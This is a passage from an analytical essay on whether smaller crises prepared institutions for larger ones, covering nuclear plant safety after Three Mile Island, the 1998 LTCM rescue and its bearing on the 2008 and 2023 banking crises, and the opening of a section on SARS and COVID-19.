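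Unlike NASA's reporting system for aviation, INPO can press companies to act. But it relies on secrecy to keep their trust, which makes it hard for anyone outside the industry to check how well it works.

INPO also took charge of SEE-IN, a programme that could have dealt with the Davis-Besse warning. INPO's *Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN) Program Description* (1982) explains the procedure. Power companies already had to report certain events to the NRC, and now mailed INPO a copy of each report at the same time. An experienced reviewer classed each event as significant, possibly significant or not significant. INPO could dismiss a report only if a second reviewer independently agreed that the event was not significant.

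INPO alerted all the companies to significant events over a computer network called Nuclear Notepad and started a deeper analysis of the causes and possible remedies. It expected 3 to 4 percent of events to be significant. If the analysis showed that plants needed to change something, INPO sent them recommendations. Each company decided how to apply these to its own reactors and reported what it had done. Reviewers also searched past reports for events that looked minor on their own but kept happening, as the valve failures had.

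This gave someone the job of deciding whether an event at one plant mattered to the others. A SEE-IN reviewer could still have made the same mistake as the NRC staff who investigated Davis-Besse in 1977 and thought it was a local problem. Requiring a second opinion made this less likely.

The NRC set up its own office to analyse operating experience. It also required changes to the reactors and how people ran them, which John Thompson of the NRC lists in its staff training slides. Plants installed indicators that showed the actual position of the relief valve, and instruments that warned operators when the core was not getting enough cooling. Before the accident, operator training had concentrated on how the equipment worked, on the assumption that people could improvise if something unexpected happened. The new procedures began from symptoms, so that if the pressure fell, for example, operators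 could act to protect the core before they knew why. They practised on full-size simulators of their own control rooms.

These changes helped with response as well as prevention. Leonard and Howitt worry that a practised routine can mislead people in an unfamiliar crisis, as it did at Three Mile Island when operators followed their training and cut off the water. Procedures based on symptoms reduce this danger because operators can follow them without recognising the accident. But the procedures still require working instruments and electricity to run the pumps.

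### Better figures and a hole in the reactor

American plants improved a great deal, according to INPO's own figures. In the early 1980s, a typical plant generated 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced at constant full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant generated more than 91 percent, and most plants went a year without an automatic shutdown. Radiation doses and workplace accident rates had both fallen by a factor of seven.

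INPO was not solely responsible for this improvement. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gives most of the credit to the power companies' own staff. Companies also had a commercial reason to keep their reactors running. The improvement still mattered for safety, because the accident at Three Mile Island began with a fault in ordinary equipment. But these figures all measure things that happen often, so they can show that plants are better run without showing how close any of them has come to a catastrophe.

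Two events in the 1980s showed that nuclear plants still had serious faults. In February 1983, the automatic shutdown system at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed twice within four days, and operators had to stop the reactor by hand. In June 1985, Davis-Besse had twelve equipment failures in a single event and lost all water supply to its steam generators. Thompson calls this a near miss that could have become a major accident. New requirements followed both events, including a rule that companies monitor how well their maintenance works.

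In 2002 Davis-Besse came close to disaster again. The plant had shut down for refuelling in February, and workers were repairing one of the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel when the tube tipped over. Water containing boric acid had leaked through cracks and eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel around the tube. The lid was about six inches thick, but at the thinnest point only three-eighths of an inch of stainless-steel lining remained. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have escaped from the reactor. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences says there was also considerable concern about whether the control rods, which pass through the lid, could still have shut the reactor down.

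There had been several signs of corrosion, but FirstEnergy, the company that ran the plant, did not act on them, probably because it put production first. Some people also hid evidence from the NRC, and in 2006 prosecutors charged two former employees and a contractor. Incident reporting is of little use when the people responsible for reporting problems hide them.

Concealment was only part of what went wrong. Plants in other countries had already had problems with similar tubes, but an NRC task force found that few people in the agency or the American industry knew this, and that some who did had wrongly decided it did not apply to American reactors. In late 2001 the NRC also let Davis-Besse postpone an inspection of the tubes. In an NRC analysis quoted by NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the agency accepted that the risk could exceed its normal guidelines but concluded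 that it would not be "undue". The Academy considers the episode a management failure at FirstEnergy, the NRC and INPO.

This time, though, the lesson reached other plants quickly. The NRC ordered closer inspections at every reactor of this general type. INPO told every American plant to study the case and later sent teams to check that they had. In spring 2003 inspectors at the South Texas Project, another nuclear plant, found unexpected deposits at the bottom of a reactor vessel. Better inspections since Davis-Besse had helped them find the flaws that caused the deposits. The industry was now much better at preventing a repeat, but the hole at Davis-Besse had come as a surprise, and workers had found it partly by luck.

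### A flood in France and a flood in Japan

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant's electricity from the grid, and a tsunami flooded its backup generators. Without power, the operators could not remove the decay heat from the reactors. Three cores melted, and hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded. Radioactive material contaminated about 250 square miles to levels above safety limits. The radiation forced almost as many people from their homes as the earthquake and tsunami did.

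A smaller accident of this kind had already happened at a French nuclear plant. On the night of 27 December 1999, a storm drove water over the sea walls at Le Blayais, on the Gironde estuary. The plant lost most of its power supplies. In one reactor, the flood disabled one of the two pairs of pumps in a vital cooling system. Losing both pairs would have endangered the plant. The walls were between 4.75 and 5.2 metres high. The month before, the plant had announced that it would raise them to 5.7 metres the following year, but its owner, EDF, delayed the work.

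EDF and its advisers spent seven years reviewing what had happened. France then improved flood protection at most of the plants at risk, at a cost of about €110 million. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences doubts that other countries learned as much. It says that two lessons, protecting the backup power supply and rehearsing what to do in a flood, would have been relevant to TEPCO, the company that owned Fukushima. Japan's regulator had already warned TEPCO about the backup power. As with the helicopter route over the Potomac, the warning reached an organisation that could have acted on it.

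Le Blayais understandably did not alarm everyone. Its generators started, its reactors stayed cool, and the event rated only 2 out of 7 on the official international scale. A winter storm in an estuary also does not look much like a tsunami. But floods have what engineers call a cliff edge. Water just below the generators does them no harm, while slightly higher water can disable them all at once. A plant that escapes flooding by half a metre may therefore be much less safe than its record suggests.

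In the United States, the NRC had pushed harder on this danger. It had told the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska to raise its flood protection from 1,009 to 1,014 feet above sea level, and the owner contested the demand for a time. In June 2011, three months after Fukushima, the Missouri River rose to almost 1,007 feet around the plant.

INPO had no authority in Japan. After the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, the industry created an international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators. By the Academy's account, it has little authority and mostly shares information. It also lacks the link to insurance premiums that gives American companies a reason to listen to INPO. Governments and companies can always find a reason why a foreign accident does not concern them. After Chernobyl, Western engineers could fairly say that their reactors were different. Soviet officials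 had less excuse, because they had essentially ignored problems at the Leningrad plant in 1975 and at Ignalina in Lithuania in 1983 that revealed weaknesses in the same design.

The lessons of Three Mile Island also fit Fukushima poorly, because the earlier accident involved a single reactor, and the roads and telephones outside the plant still worked. Fukushima involved several damaged reactors in the middle of a regional disaster. After Three Mile Island, more engineers used probabilistic safety assessment, in which they list the ways an accident could develop and estimate the probability of each step. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) criticises these models for treating one reactor at a time in ideal surroundings, although an earthquake or flood affects a whole area. Specialists reply that the method can include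 such events, but that people have applied it too narrowly.

Even American plants were not fully ready for an accident on this scale. After Fukushima, NRC inspectors found that some sites had not prepared properly for trouble at more than one reactor at once. The Diablo Canyon plant in California had no agreement with the National Guard to deliver diesel fuel if the main road was blocked.

Japan's response shows that preparing for one kind of disaster may not prepare a country for another. Japan has long experience of earthquakes, and its response to the earthquake and tsunami, which killed perhaps 20,000 people, won wide praise. Its response to the nuclear accident did not, and in its report to the International Atomic Energy Agency the government admitted that staff had not had enough training for severe accidents. Poor communication delayed urgent steps such as pumping water into two of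 the reactors. Other countries offered help, but nobody in the government had the job of matching their offers to what Japan needed.

### Smaller accidents and a heavier tail

In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) looked at whether nuclear accidents around the world had become less severe. They collected 174 events from 1946 to 2014, counting anything at a nuclear facility that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. They estimated the cost of each in 2013 dollars, adding $6 million for every death. Fukushima made up nearly 60 percent of the total cost.

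The comparison between periods includes only events that cost more than $20 million, since smaller ones often go unreported. The data contain 44 such events from before 1980 and 59 from after. The median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million. The number of accidents per reactor also fell, but it has been roughly level since the late 1980s, which amounts to about one accident a year worldwide.

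The largest accidents did not follow the same trend. Before 1980, the probability of an accident fell off exponentially as its cost increased. After 1980, costs had a *heavy tail*, meaning that the few largest events made up much of the total. They fit what statisticians call a Pareto distribution. For an event that has already passed the $20 million threshold, the probability that it costs more than *x* million dollars is:

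P(cost > x) = (x / 20)^−0.55

The exponent, 0.55, determines how quickly accidents become rarer as their cost rises, and a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. About 28 percent of events above the threshold cost at least ten times the threshold, or $200 million (10^−0.55 ≈ 0.28). About 8 percent cost at least a hundred times the threshold, or $2 billion. For a rough comparison, the middle column of this table uses an exponential curve with the same threshold and the pre-1980 median.

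| Cost of the accident | Exponential curve with the pre-1980 median | Pareto curve for events after 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| More than $200 million | 62% | 28% |
| More than $2 billion | 0.5% | 8% |
| More than $20 billion | practically none | 2% |

Only the first row suggests that accidents had become much less severe; the other two suggest the opposite.

With a tail this heavy, past losses are a poor guide to future ones. A Pareto distribution with an exponent below 1 has no finite average, because larger events don't become rare fast enough to offset their size. Real accidents must have some upper limit, but nobody knows what it is. Wheatley and colleagues estimate that the world should expect about $1.5 billion of damage a year if nothing worse than Fukushima can happen, and about $5.5 billion if an accident ten times as costly is possible. We can't tell which is right from a long record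 of small incidents.

Sornette and colleagues offer a simple model of how a heavy tail could arise. Each accident either stops at a safety barrier or breaks through it, and each breakthrough multiplies the damage. If 28 percent of accidents get past each barrier and the damage then grows tenfold, the result is close to the Pareto curve above. In this model, if plants halve the number of accidents that start, they halve the number of every size, but large accidents remain just as common relative to small ones. To make large accidents a smaller share of the total, plants have to get better at stopping an accident once it has begun.

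Their data seemed to fit this explanation. In an earlier set of 99 events, the rate of incidents fell by roughly 70 percent after Chernobyl, but the distribution of costs did not change significantly between periods. They concluded that the industry had become better at preventing accidents but not much better at limiting them. The 2015 study had more data and found that the distribution did change, around the time of Three Mile Island. The tail of the cost distribution may have become heavier or may have been heavy from the start, but neither study found that it had become lighter.

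Wheatley and colleagues also raise the possibility that safety measures may prevent small accidents but lead to larger ones. Their figures are consistent with this but don't establish it, and there are several reasons to be careful even with the basic comparison.

Companies probably reported more small events after Three Mile Island. As the researchers acknowledge, that would lower the median even if plants had become no safer. It would not explain why very expensive accidents make up a larger share, since extra small events would reduce that share.

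But very few of the accidents were expensive. Eight percent of 59 is fewer than five, so one more or less would make a real difference. The choice of 1980 as the dividing line also matters, because it puts Three Mile Island, which happened in March 1979, in the earlier period. The President's Commission estimated that accident's cost at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion, or roughly $3 billion to $6 billion in 2013 money. The exponential curve in the table gives almost no probability to an accident of that size.

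The cost estimates are also open to dispute, because they come partly from newspapers and press releases and combine very different kinds of loss. In the commission's middle estimate, about two-thirds of the cost of Three Mile Island was for replacement electricity, which is a real loss to a power company but a poor measure of how much danger anyone was in.

The researchers tried to get around this by also looking at how much radioactivity was released. The four largest releases were at Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym, a Soviet site where a waste tank exploded in 1957. All four were larger than the pattern of smaller releases would predict. The researchers call these outliers "dragon-kings" and suggest that, past a certain point, an accident runs out of control. This would support Quarantelli's view that catastrophes differ in kind from smaller events. However, the analysis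 rests on only 15 releases, and Three Mile Island fits awkwardly among the largest because almost everything that escaped there was chemically inert gas, with very little of the more dangerous iodine. Sornette and colleagues had not counted it as a large release in their earlier paper.

Wheatley and colleagues calculated a 50 percent chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. They call the uncertainty in this estimate "tremendous". The estimate also does not account for any improvements made because of Fukushima, which were too recent to measure.

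Their study covers the whole world, but INPO, SEE-IN and the NRC's new rules were American and did not apply in the Soviet Union or Japan, where the two costliest accidents after 1980 happened. American reactors have had no meltdown since 1979. That is consistent with the reforms having worked, but meltdowns would have been rare even without them, so luck could explain part of the record.

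## Did containing earlier financial crises prepare banks and regulators for 2008?

On 19 October 1987 the American stock market lost more than a fifth of its value. The next morning the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said it was ready to supply the financial system with money. It cut interest rates and pressed banks to keep lending to the firms that traded shares. The market steadied, and no recession followed. Stock exchanges later introduced automatic trading pauses for when prices fall very fast.

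The authorities contained two more large crises over the next twenty years. In 1998 Russia's default nearly bankrupted a big hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy people and institutions), and many of the world's largest banks stood to lose money with it. Then the internet boom ended, and the NASDAQ index of mostly technology shares fell by almost two-thirds between March 2000 and March 2001. The attacks of 11 September and the bankruptcies of Enron and WorldCom followed, but the recession was mild and the big banks survived.

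The crisis that began in 2007 was far larger. American house prices fell, banks around the world lost money on securities backed by mortgages, and lenders stopped renewing the short-term loans that many of those banks depended on. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, even sound companies struggled to borrow, and the recession became the worst since the 1930s.

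Bankers could have learned from the earlier crises to take less risk, and the authorities could have learned how to stop a panic. The events of 1998 are the best test of both because they were so similar to those of 2008.

### How Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed

John Meriwether's hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), employed well-known traders and two winners of the Nobel prize in economics. It mostly bet that gaps between prices would narrow. For example, when riskier bonds paid unusually high interest compared with safe ones, LTCM bought the riskier bonds and bet against the safe ones. Each bet earned little, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the bets bigger.

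The official account is *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. Ronald Reagan created the group, which brings together the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators, after the 1987 crash. LTCM began 1998 with $4.8 billion of capital and by August held about $125 billion of assets. Its *leverage*, the ratio of assets to capital, was more than 25 to 1 even measured against its January capital. At that ratio, a 4 percent fall in the value of its assets would wipe out the capital.

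On 17 August Russia defaulted on part of its debt. Investors everywhere sold risky securities, including many unconnected to Russia, and bought safe ones. The gaps that LTCM had expected to narrow widened in almost all its markets at once. The fund lost $1.8 billion in August, leaving $2.3 billion in capital. Its leverage more than doubled to about 55 to 1, mainly because its capital had shrunk.

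LTCM needed to sell, but its positions were so large that selling them would push prices down further and add to its losses. Its lenders revalued its positions every day and demanded more collateral. By 21 September it was in danger of defaulting within two days.

This was a problem for the lenders too. LTCM had derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other prices) with about 50 firms. If it defaulted, those firms would all rush to replace the contracts and sell the collateral in markets where few people were buying. LTCM estimated that its 17 largest trading partners would lose a total of $3 billion to $5 billion. The Federal Reserve worried more about how the rush would affect everyone else, and thought some markets might stop working for a day or longer.

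On 23 September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together the heads of the most exposed firms. Another group of investors offered to buy LTCM that morning, but the deal fell through. By the evening fourteen firms had agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90 percent of the fund. Bear Stearns, which handled the fund's trades, refused to contribute. The Federal Reserve put in no money. LTCM's owners lost most of their investment, and its lenders avoided a default and later closed its positions in an orderly way.

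The Federal Reserve also cut interest rates three times in seven weeks. Companies that could no longer borrow in the markets turned to commercial banks, which lent far more than usual, and the economy avoided a slump.

### The lessons of 1999

The President's Working Group understood much of what had gone wrong at LTCM. The fund had spread its money across many countries and markets, but its bets were nearly all of the same type, so they failed together. Its risk models relied on prices from recent, calmer years. Its lenders had asked for little information because they admired its founders and wanted its business. Each lender had limited its own dealings with the fund, but none knew how much it had borrowed in total.

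The group also warned that hedge funds were not the only firms that borrowed too much. LTCM's leverage was 28 to 1 at the end of 1997, and a year later the average at the five largest American investment banks was 27 to 1. These banks had more varied sources of income and funding than LTCM, but ten years later three of the five (Bear Stearns, Lehman and Merrill Lynch) had failed or sold themselves to avoid failing.

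The table lists the group's main recommendations and what came of them.

| Recommendation in 1999 | What happened before the crisis |
|---|---|
| Banks should lend to hedge funds more carefully | Bank regulators issued guidance, and twelve large firms worked on common standards |
| Large hedge funds should publish quarterly reports | Congress did not require it |
| Regulators should be able to examine the unregulated affiliates of securities firms | From 2004 the five big investment banks accepted this supervision voluntarily |
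| Capital rules should reflect risk more closely | Regulators gave large firms more freedom to use their own risk models |
| A bankrupt firm's trading partners should be able to settle their contracts at once | Congress strengthened this right in 2005 |

The group did not recommend regulating hedge funds directly. It feared this could drive them offshore, according to American Banker's *Clinton Panel*. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required most hedge fund managers to register with it, but a court struck down the rule in 2006.

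Lenders probably did become better at dealing with hedge funds. In September 2006 a fund called Amaranth lost about $6 billion on natural gas, more than LTCM had, and the markets barely reacted. But in 2008 the main source of danger was the banks. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the auditing office of Congress, had criticised regulators for still examining firms and markets individually and missing the links between them. Regulators had fixed the particular problem that LTCM exposed, much as nuclear plants learned to look for corrosion after Davis-Besse, but not their more general failure to look for those links.

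Two of the changes in the table may have made things worse. The group had said that LTCM's models underestimated extreme losses, yet regulators then relied more on models to decide how much capital a firm needed. The right to settle contracts immediately protects a lender when a borrower fails, but the group had recognised that many lenders using it together could drive prices down.

In an interview quoted by Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, LTCM's former general counsel said the United States had seen a near-catastrophe and then "decided to double-down". He pointed to laws that let commercial banks combine with securities firms and left many derivatives unregulated. The President's Working Group had expected caution to fade, writing in April 1999, seven months after the rescue, that "even painful lessons recede from memory with time". By then, banks had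 already begun to ease their terms for hedge funds.

### The same banks did badly again

*This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) tested whether banks that suffered in the 1998 crisis did better in 2008. Under the *learning hypothesis*, a bad experience leads a bank to take less risk or change how it works, so the banks that did worst in 1998 should do relatively well in 2008. Under the *business model hypothesis*, a bank is vulnerable because of how it makes money and does not change this after a crisis, so the same banks should do badly both times. A third possibility is that every crisis is different, so a bank's performance in one does not predict its performance in the next.

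They took 347 American banks and similar firms that existed in both 1998 and 2006. For the first crisis they measured the fall in each bank's share price from 3 August 1998 to its lowest point that year, which averaged 26 percent. For the second they measured the annual return on its shares from July 2007 to December 2008, which averaged minus 31 percent. The simplest version of their regression is:

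return in 2007–08 = a + 0.66 × return in 1998

The second number was clearly positive, as the business model hypothesis predicts, and not negative, as the learning hypothesis predicts. Banks whose shares fell 10 percentage points further in 1998 lost on average 6.6 percentage points a year more in the second crisis. The effect was somewhat smaller, but remained, when the researchers controlled for the banks' size, leverage and other characteristics in 2006. It was about as strong as the effect of leverage.

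Most of the effect came from the banks that had suffered most and so had the most to learn. The worst-performing fifth in 1998 lost almost 23 percentage points a year more in 2007–08 than the best-performing fifth. The middle three fifths did not differ reliably from the best.

Banks with lower returns in 1998 were also more likely to fail. By the end of 2009, 26 of the 347 banks (7.5 percent) had failed. A bank whose 1998 return was 12.5 percentage points (one standard deviation) lower than another's had a probability of failing that was 5 percentage points higher, a difference equal to two-thirds of the average failure rate.

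Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that the link was specifically between the two crises, which suggests these shares were not simply poor investments. Returns in a calm period of 1997 did not predict those in 2007–08, and returns in the 1998 crisis did not predict those in the calm period of 2005–06. The link was also no weaker or stronger at the roughly 43 percent of banks that had the same chief executive in 1998 and 2006, so the chief executive did not explain it either.

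The researchers then looked at the 51 banks that were in the worst-performing third both times. Chance alone would put about 39 there (a ninth of 347), so plenty of banks that did badly in one crisis did not in the other. But the 51 did have several things in common:

| | Worst third in both crises | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term borrowing, share of liabilities, 1997 | 27% | 9% |
| Short-term borrowing, share of liabilities, 2006 | 18% | 8.5% |
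| Customer deposits, share of liabilities, 1997 | 59% | 84% |
| Customer deposits, share of liabilities, 2006 | 65% | 79% |

Their leverage was about 30 percent higher before both crises. They had also been growing faster in the preceding three years, by 45 percent before 1998 and 70 percent before 2007. Relying on short-term loans is dangerous because a bank has to keep getting lenders to renew them, and fast growth is dangerous because a bank may accept worse borrowers. But these traits do not fully explain the result. Adding growth to the regression reduced the effect of 1998 by about a quarter, and adding short-term borrowing did not change it.

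Some bankers did learn from the 1998 crisis. A Goldman Sachs executive who remembered it got permission in 2004 to arrange longer-term funding. A senior executive at Credit Suisse told one of the researchers that his bank had done relatively well in 2008 because of what it had learned from its difficulties ten years earlier. Lehman's chief executive also said in March 2008, "We learned a ton in '98", but Lehman went bankrupt six months later.

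The regression compares banks only with one another, so it can't rule out that all of them became a little more cautious after 1998. It also leaves out banks that disappeared before 2006. When the test gave less weight to extreme cases, the result for the whole sample was weaker and no longer statistically significant by the usual standards. Fahlenbrach and colleagues also acknowledge that banks may have tried to buy safer assets after 1998 and been unlucky, since many mortgage securities that looked very safe did badly. The banks' funding is harder to excuse, because the 1998 crisis had shown how quickly short-term lenders could withdraw.

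Even so, a bank that kept its business model hadn't necessarily failed to learn. Its managers may have understood the danger and decided that the profits in good years justified the risk. That could be a reasonable choice for shareholders, who can lose only what they invested, even if it is bad for the economy.

The findings also weaken the case against the laws that LTCM's general counsel criticised, because some of the banks' vulnerability already existed in 1998, before Congress passed those laws.

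### Success becomes a doctrine

In the early 2000s, economists began to talk of a *Great Moderation*. Since the mid-1980s, growth and inflation in the United States had varied much less than before, and recessions had been rare and mild. Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued in a 2004 speech that better monetary policy had produced much of this stability, though he accepted that changes in the economy and good luck had also contributed.

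Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman from 1987 to 2006, drew confidence from earlier crises. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Deregulation Redux*, a chapter of the official inquiry into 2008, describes his "spare tire" theory that companies could borrow in the markets if banks got into trouble, and from banks if the markets froze. This had worked in 1998. But big banks then moved further into trading and securities, and investment banks bought small banks that could take deposits. By 2007 the two sources of credit were much more likely to fail together.

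The end of the internet boom brought more reassurance. Banks had used derivatives to pass on part of their losses from Enron and other bankrupt companies. Greenspan said that the market for these derivatives appeared to have worked well but was too new to have been thoroughly tested. His deputy, Roger Ferguson, called the banks' resilience the most remarkable fact of the period. But several banks had also helped Enron hide its debts. Richard Spillenkothen, who ran the Federal Reserve's banking supervision, told the commission that some Fed governors were "clearly unimpressed" when staff presented the evidence.

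Greenspan also argued that a central bank should wait for a bubble in share or house prices to burst and then limit the harm, because trying to burst it would do a lot of damage and have unpredictable results. He had a reasonable case, since it is hard to recognise a bubble at the time and raising interest rates hurts the whole economy. The Federal Reserve seemed to prove him right after the internet crash, when it cut its main rate from 6.5 percent to 1 percent. But falling share prices had mostly hurt investors who owned shares outright. The housing bubble did more damage because households and banks had borrowed so heavily to pay for it.

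This policy could encourage *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Investors spoke of a "Greenspan put", after a type of contract that protects its owner if prices fall. Lawrence Lindsey, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, told the commission that people had convinced themselves the world was less risky, and that rational investors in such a world should "lay on more risk". This confidence may have come from expecting a rescue, but surviving a near miss can also make people feel safer, even if nobody has promised to help them.

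It is hard to say how much moral hazard the 1998 rescue caused. LTCM's owners lost most of their money, which gave others little reason to copy them. Its lenders avoided a default but had to pay for the rescue themselves. Harvey Miller, Lehman's bankruptcy lawyer, said hedge funds expected the Federal Reserve to save Lehman because of LTCM. The Fed had also given them a more recent reason to expect a rescue in March 2008, when it lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan buy Bear Stearns.

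Banks' results in the 1998 and 2008 crises offer indirect evidence on whether expecting a rescue kept them from changing after 1998. If it did, the link between a bank's results in the two crises should be strongest at the very largest banks, which were the most likely to be rescued. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found the link only among the larger half of their sample, but it was no stronger at banks with more than $50 billion of assets. Moral hazard may still have encouraged all banks to take more risk, but it does not explain well why the same banks got into trouble twice.

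### Do calm years make a crisis more likely?

The economist Hyman Minsky argued in the 1970s that "stability is destabilizing", because people who see little risk borrow and lend more until the system becomes fragile. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) tested this idea in *Learning from History*, using up to 211 years of data from 60 countries and a record of 259 banking crises.

For each country and year, they measured how much share prices moved from month to month, known as volatility. Some countries and periods are always more volatile than others, so they compared this figure with the country's own long-term trend. They used only earlier data to calculate the trend, so that hindsight could not influence it. If σ is volatility and τ is the trend, then:

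low volatility = σ − τ when σ is below τ, and 0 otherwise

They then tested whether low volatility over several years predicted the start of a banking crisis, controlling for national income, inflation, government debt, political institutions and recent crises.

Long periods of unusually low volatility predicted crises even after accounting for these other factors, while volatility alone did not. The effect was largest over five years, when a 1 percent drop in volatility relative to its trend went with a 1.01 percent rise in the probability of a crisis. The rise was 0.64 percent over one year and 0.84 percent over ten, perhaps because people need several years to grow confident and eventually come to see the calm as normal. In smaller sets of more recent data, low volatility also came before faster growth in lending and higher leverage at financial firms, as Minsky expected.

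This supports part of the case that success before 2008 led to false confidence. The calm of the mid-2000s and the growth in borrowing both fit the pattern. But the study measures calm rather than rescues, so it doesn't show whether investors relaxed because the Federal Reserve had protected them or because nothing was going wrong.

The Great Moderation as a whole is also a less obvious example of calm than its name suggests. Although the economy was steady for two decades, average stock market volatility across countries in this data was higher from 1985 to 2006 than in any of the earlier periods the researchers compared.

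Danielsson and colleagues also found that countries that had been through a banking crisis in the previous five years were less likely to have another. They suggest that people may become more cautious for a while. Another possible reason is that the crisis has already closed the weakest banks and reduced lending. If caution lasts only about five years, any caution from 1998 would have faded well before 2007.

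### What worked once 2008 came

On Friday 12 September 2008, the New York Fed called the heads of the big banks together again, this time to save Lehman. Officials said there would be no public money and asked the banks to arrange a private rescue, partly on the model of LTCM. The banks worked on a plan to finance Lehman's worst assets so that the British bank Barclays could buy the rest, but the British regulator would not let Barclays go ahead without a shareholder vote. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday.

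Even without the British objection, a private rescue like the one in 1998 would have had less chance of working. Fourteen mostly healthy firms had shared the $3.6 billion bill then, but now many of the possible rescuers were in danger themselves. Merrill Lynch sold itself to Bank of America that same weekend. Its former chief executive Stanley O'Neal, who was its finance chief in 1998, told the commission he had learned then that a longer panic would have done Merrill irreparable harm. On Tuesday the Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which had joined a bid for LTCM in 1998.

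Quarantelli pointed out that in a catastrophe, neighbours who would normally send help need it themselves. The same is true of private financial firms, but it was not true of the Federal Reserve, which can create money and could keep lending when no one else would.

The authorities did much better where they had a practised routine. On 25 September, ten days after Lehman's bankruptcy, regulators closed Washington Mutual, the largest bank ever to fail in the United States. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks, sold it to JPMorgan. Its branches opened as usual the next morning, and depositors lost nothing. The FDIC had dealt with about 1,600 failed or failing banks between 1980 and 1994, so its staff knew what to do. But its powers did not extend to investment banks such as Lehman.

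Experience also helped the Federal Reserve. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it arranged to lend dollars to the European Central Bank and the Bank of England so that they could supply their own banks. It made similar arrangements with the European and Swiss central banks in December 2007 and extended them to many more countries in 2008. Bernanke, now chairman, had spent much of his academic career studying how the Federal Reserve let banks collapse in the 1930s, and he was determined not to let that happen again.

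The response was expensive and often improvised. Congress rejected a $700 billion rescue fund, then passed it four days later. Still, American unemployment peaked at 10 percent, compared with about 25 percent in the Great Depression. The emergency measures explain only part of that difference, because modern governments also spend more on benefits and cushion slumps in other ways. But the outcome would very likely have been worse if the authorities had let the banks fail as they did in the 1930s.

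The smaller crises deserve only part of the credit for this. Deposit insurance and the emergency power that the Federal Reserve used to lend to Bear Stearns and AIG both came from the Great Depression. The crises of 1987, 1998 and 2001 gave the authorities practice in acting quickly, a few tested methods and, perhaps most importantly, the confidence to use them. That confidence had also made them less worried about bubbles, so the earlier successes probably weakened the effort to prevent the 2008 crisis even though they improved the response to it.

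### March 2023

After 2008, regulators made banks hold more capital and more assets they could sell quickly. They tested each year whether large banks could survive a severe recession and required the biggest to plan for their own failure. In 2023, trouble at three American banks and one Swiss bank tested these reforms.

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It had the two traits that Fahlenbrach and colleagues had found in the most vulnerable banks, fast growth and funding that could leave quickly. Its funding came from deposits, and about 94 percent of that money was uninsured because it was above the FDIC's $250,000 limit. The bank had put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds, which carry almost no risk of default but lose value when interest rates rise, and rates rose steeply in 2022. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion and requested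 about $100 billion more for the next day. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

The 2008 crisis seemed to show that banks should hold bonds that were safe from default. The main scenarios in the Federal Reserve's 2022 stress tests assumed a recession with low interest rates, as in 2008. Silicon Valley Bank did not yet have to take the tests anyway, partly because Congress had loosened the rules for medium-sized banks in 2018. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

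Once the run began, the authorities moved fast. On 12 March they closed Signature Bank in New York and promised to protect every depositor there and at Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve offered other banks loans against the face value of their government bonds, even though the bonds' market price had fallen. On 16 March eleven large banks deposited $30 billion with a struggling rival, First Republic. Healthy banks had rescued Long-Term Capital Management in much the same way in 1998, but First Republic kept losing money and customers and failed on 1 May.

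In Switzerland, customers were leaving Credit Suisse. One of its executives had credited the lessons of 1998 for the bank's survival in 2008. Its capital was above the legal minimum, but years of scandals and losses had destroyed people's trust. Swiss officials had a plan for winding it up, as the new rules required, but they feared that using the plan would set off a wider panic, so on 19 March 2023 they arranged for UBS to buy the bank with state support.

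The reforms did protect the largest American banks, which had enough capital to take in deposits from customers leaving smaller ones. But the authorities stopped the panic by promising more than the law required, as they had in 2008. Large depositors at medium-sized banks now have more reason to expect protection, which gives them less reason to check whether their bank is safe.

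## Did SARS prepare East Asia for COVID-19?

On 31 December 2019, a medical officer at Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control came across a screenshot of messages between health workers in Wuhan about an outbreak there. The agency immediately contacted China and the World Health Organization (WHO). By the next day it was checking passengers on direct flights from Wuhan, according to *The Taiwan Model for Combating COVID-19* (2020), by Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare. Taiwan confirmed its first case of COVID-19 three weeks later, on 21 January.

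Taiwan's officials were watching for this kind of news because of SARS. Most SARS deaths in 2003 were in mainland China (349) and Hong Kong (299). Canada had 43 deaths, Taiwan 37 and Singapore 33, and no other country had more than five. South Korea had only three cases and no deaths. Its own lesson came in 2015, when a traveller brought home MERS, a deadlier coronavirus from the Middle East. MERS infected 186 people there and killed 38.

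The viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19 are closely related, and health workers use many of the same measures against both. If handling a small crisis can prepare an institution for a much larger one, handling SARS should have prepared East Asian institutions for COVID-19.

### What the earlier outbreaks left behind

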